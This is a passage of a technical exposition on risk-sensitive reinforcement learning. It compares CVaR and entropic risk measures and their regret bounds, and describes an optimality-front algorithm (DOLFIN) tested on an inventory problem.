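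It is fairer to fix a return distribution and find the β at which the entropic value equals CVaR. The next table shows this comparison for two policies with returns between 0 and 10. The first policy collects ten independent rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second returns 0 with 1% probability and 10 otherwise. The multiples are again ratios of leading terms to the risk-neutral rate. For CVaR the multiple is 1/√τ, after rescaling the returns and accounting for transitions that change with the step.

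| τ | CVaR multiple | Ten coins: β | Ten coins: entropic multiple | Rare failure: β | Rare failure: entropic multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | −1.03 | 17 | −0.13 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 2.0 | −1.75 | 360 | −0.24 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 | −2.7 | 25,000 | −0.39 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 4.5 | −3.8 | 4.7 million | −0.52 | 2.6 |

The entropic bound is smaller than the CVaR bound at every level for the rare failure, but a million times larger at τ = 5% for the ten coins. Most returns in the lower tail of the ten coins are not very bad, so the entropic value can fall as low as CVaR only by putting most of its weight on the worst outcome. At β = −3.8, the tilted distribution gives 80% of its weight to a return of 0, which occurs once in 1,024 episodes, while CVaR at 5% gives it 2%.

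The factor of a million still exaggerates the difference, because both multiples assume the worst MDP. The proofs use the variability of the returns that the learner actually encounters. If every policy it played had the ten-coin distribution, the leading term of the entropic bound would be only a single-digit factor larger than that of the CVaR bound. The second term of the entropic bound would still be enormous, because it contains exp(38).

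The ranking also depends on how tight the proven bounds are. Wang, Liang and colleagues prove one theorem for both measures, with a factor of 1/τ for CVaR and (exp(|β|) − 1)/|β| for the entropic measure when returns are scaled to [0, 1]. For the rare failure at τ = 5%, the factor is 20 for CVaR and 35 for the entropic measure, which reverses the order.

### Planning for CVaR with entropic measures

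A designer who cares about CVaR can still use exponential utility as a tool. For any negative β, Chernoff's bound on tail probabilities leads to

CVaR_τ(R) ≥ V_β(R) − log(1/τ)/|β|,

where V_β is the entropic value. The largest right-hand side over all β is the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which scales with the rewards as CVaR does. For the ten coins at τ = 5%, the best choice is β = −1.9. It guarantees a CVaR of at least 1.34, and the true figure is 1.77. The entropic multiple at this β is about 700, far below the 4.7 million for exact matching.

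A small |β|H also limits what the inequality can guarantee. For returns between 0 and H, the inequality is uninformative at τ = 5% unless |β|H exceeds log 20, or about 3. At |β|H = 10, the deduction is still 30% of the range.

Only finitely many policies are optimal for some β, so Marthe and colleagues compute all of those for β ≤ 0, a set they call the optimality front. They then evaluate each policy directly on the measure of interest and keep the best. Their algorithm, DOLFIN, works backwards through the steps and stores return distributions. At each state, it uses the gap between the best and second-best actions to calculate how far β can move before the best action could change, then moves β that far. Near a change, it switches to small fixed increments. In one test, it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a regular grid of β values.

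They tested it on a shop with room for 10 items, random demand and a horizon of 10. The front contained 20 policies. In the table, "step-by-step" means applying the chosen risk measure afresh at every step.

| Method | CVaR, 5% | CVaR, 10% | Chance of at most a quarter of the best mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality front | 32.54 | 35.56 | 0.0013% |
| Optimising the exponential bound | 32.28 | 35.46 | 0.0023% |
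| Risk-neutral policy | 31.45 | 34.68 | 0.011% |
| Step-by-step | 30.00 | 33.80 | 0.15% |
| Best history-dependent policy | not reported | not reported | 0.00006% |

The best CVaR on the front was about 3% better than the risk-neutral policy's. Value at risk, the quantile itself, rose from 36 to 37 at the 5% level and did not improve at 10%. The best policy on the front made a very low return nine times less likely than under the risk-neutral policy, but the best history-dependent policy reduced that probability by a further factor of 20. Every policy on the front ignores the reward already collected, so in the earlier two-step example none can exceed a CVaR of 0.5, although 0.75 is possible.

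### If the transitions are unknown

Marthe and colleagues assume a known model and leave open the case where the learner does not know it. The exponential lower bounds do not settle that case, because they apply to regret measured in entropic value. In the two-action problem with β = −0.5 and H = 40, failures have a probability of about two in a billion. If one action's failure probability is higher by Δ, choosing it lowers the entropic value by about 485 million × Δ but lowers CVaR at τ = 5% by only 800 × Δ, so a learner judged by CVaR can ignore that difference.

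Comparing a short list of candidate policies also takes a manageable number of episodes. The standard error of a CVaR estimate from n episodes is at most about H/√(τn), so with H = 10 and τ = 5%, 8,000 episodes per policy reduce it to at most about 0.5. Producing the list is harder, because a front computed from estimated transition probabilities may omit good policies, and its errors are hardest to control at the most negative values of β. Proving a regret bound for the combined procedure would require showing that these errors lower CVaR only slightly, and accounting for the loss from ignoring the reward already collected.
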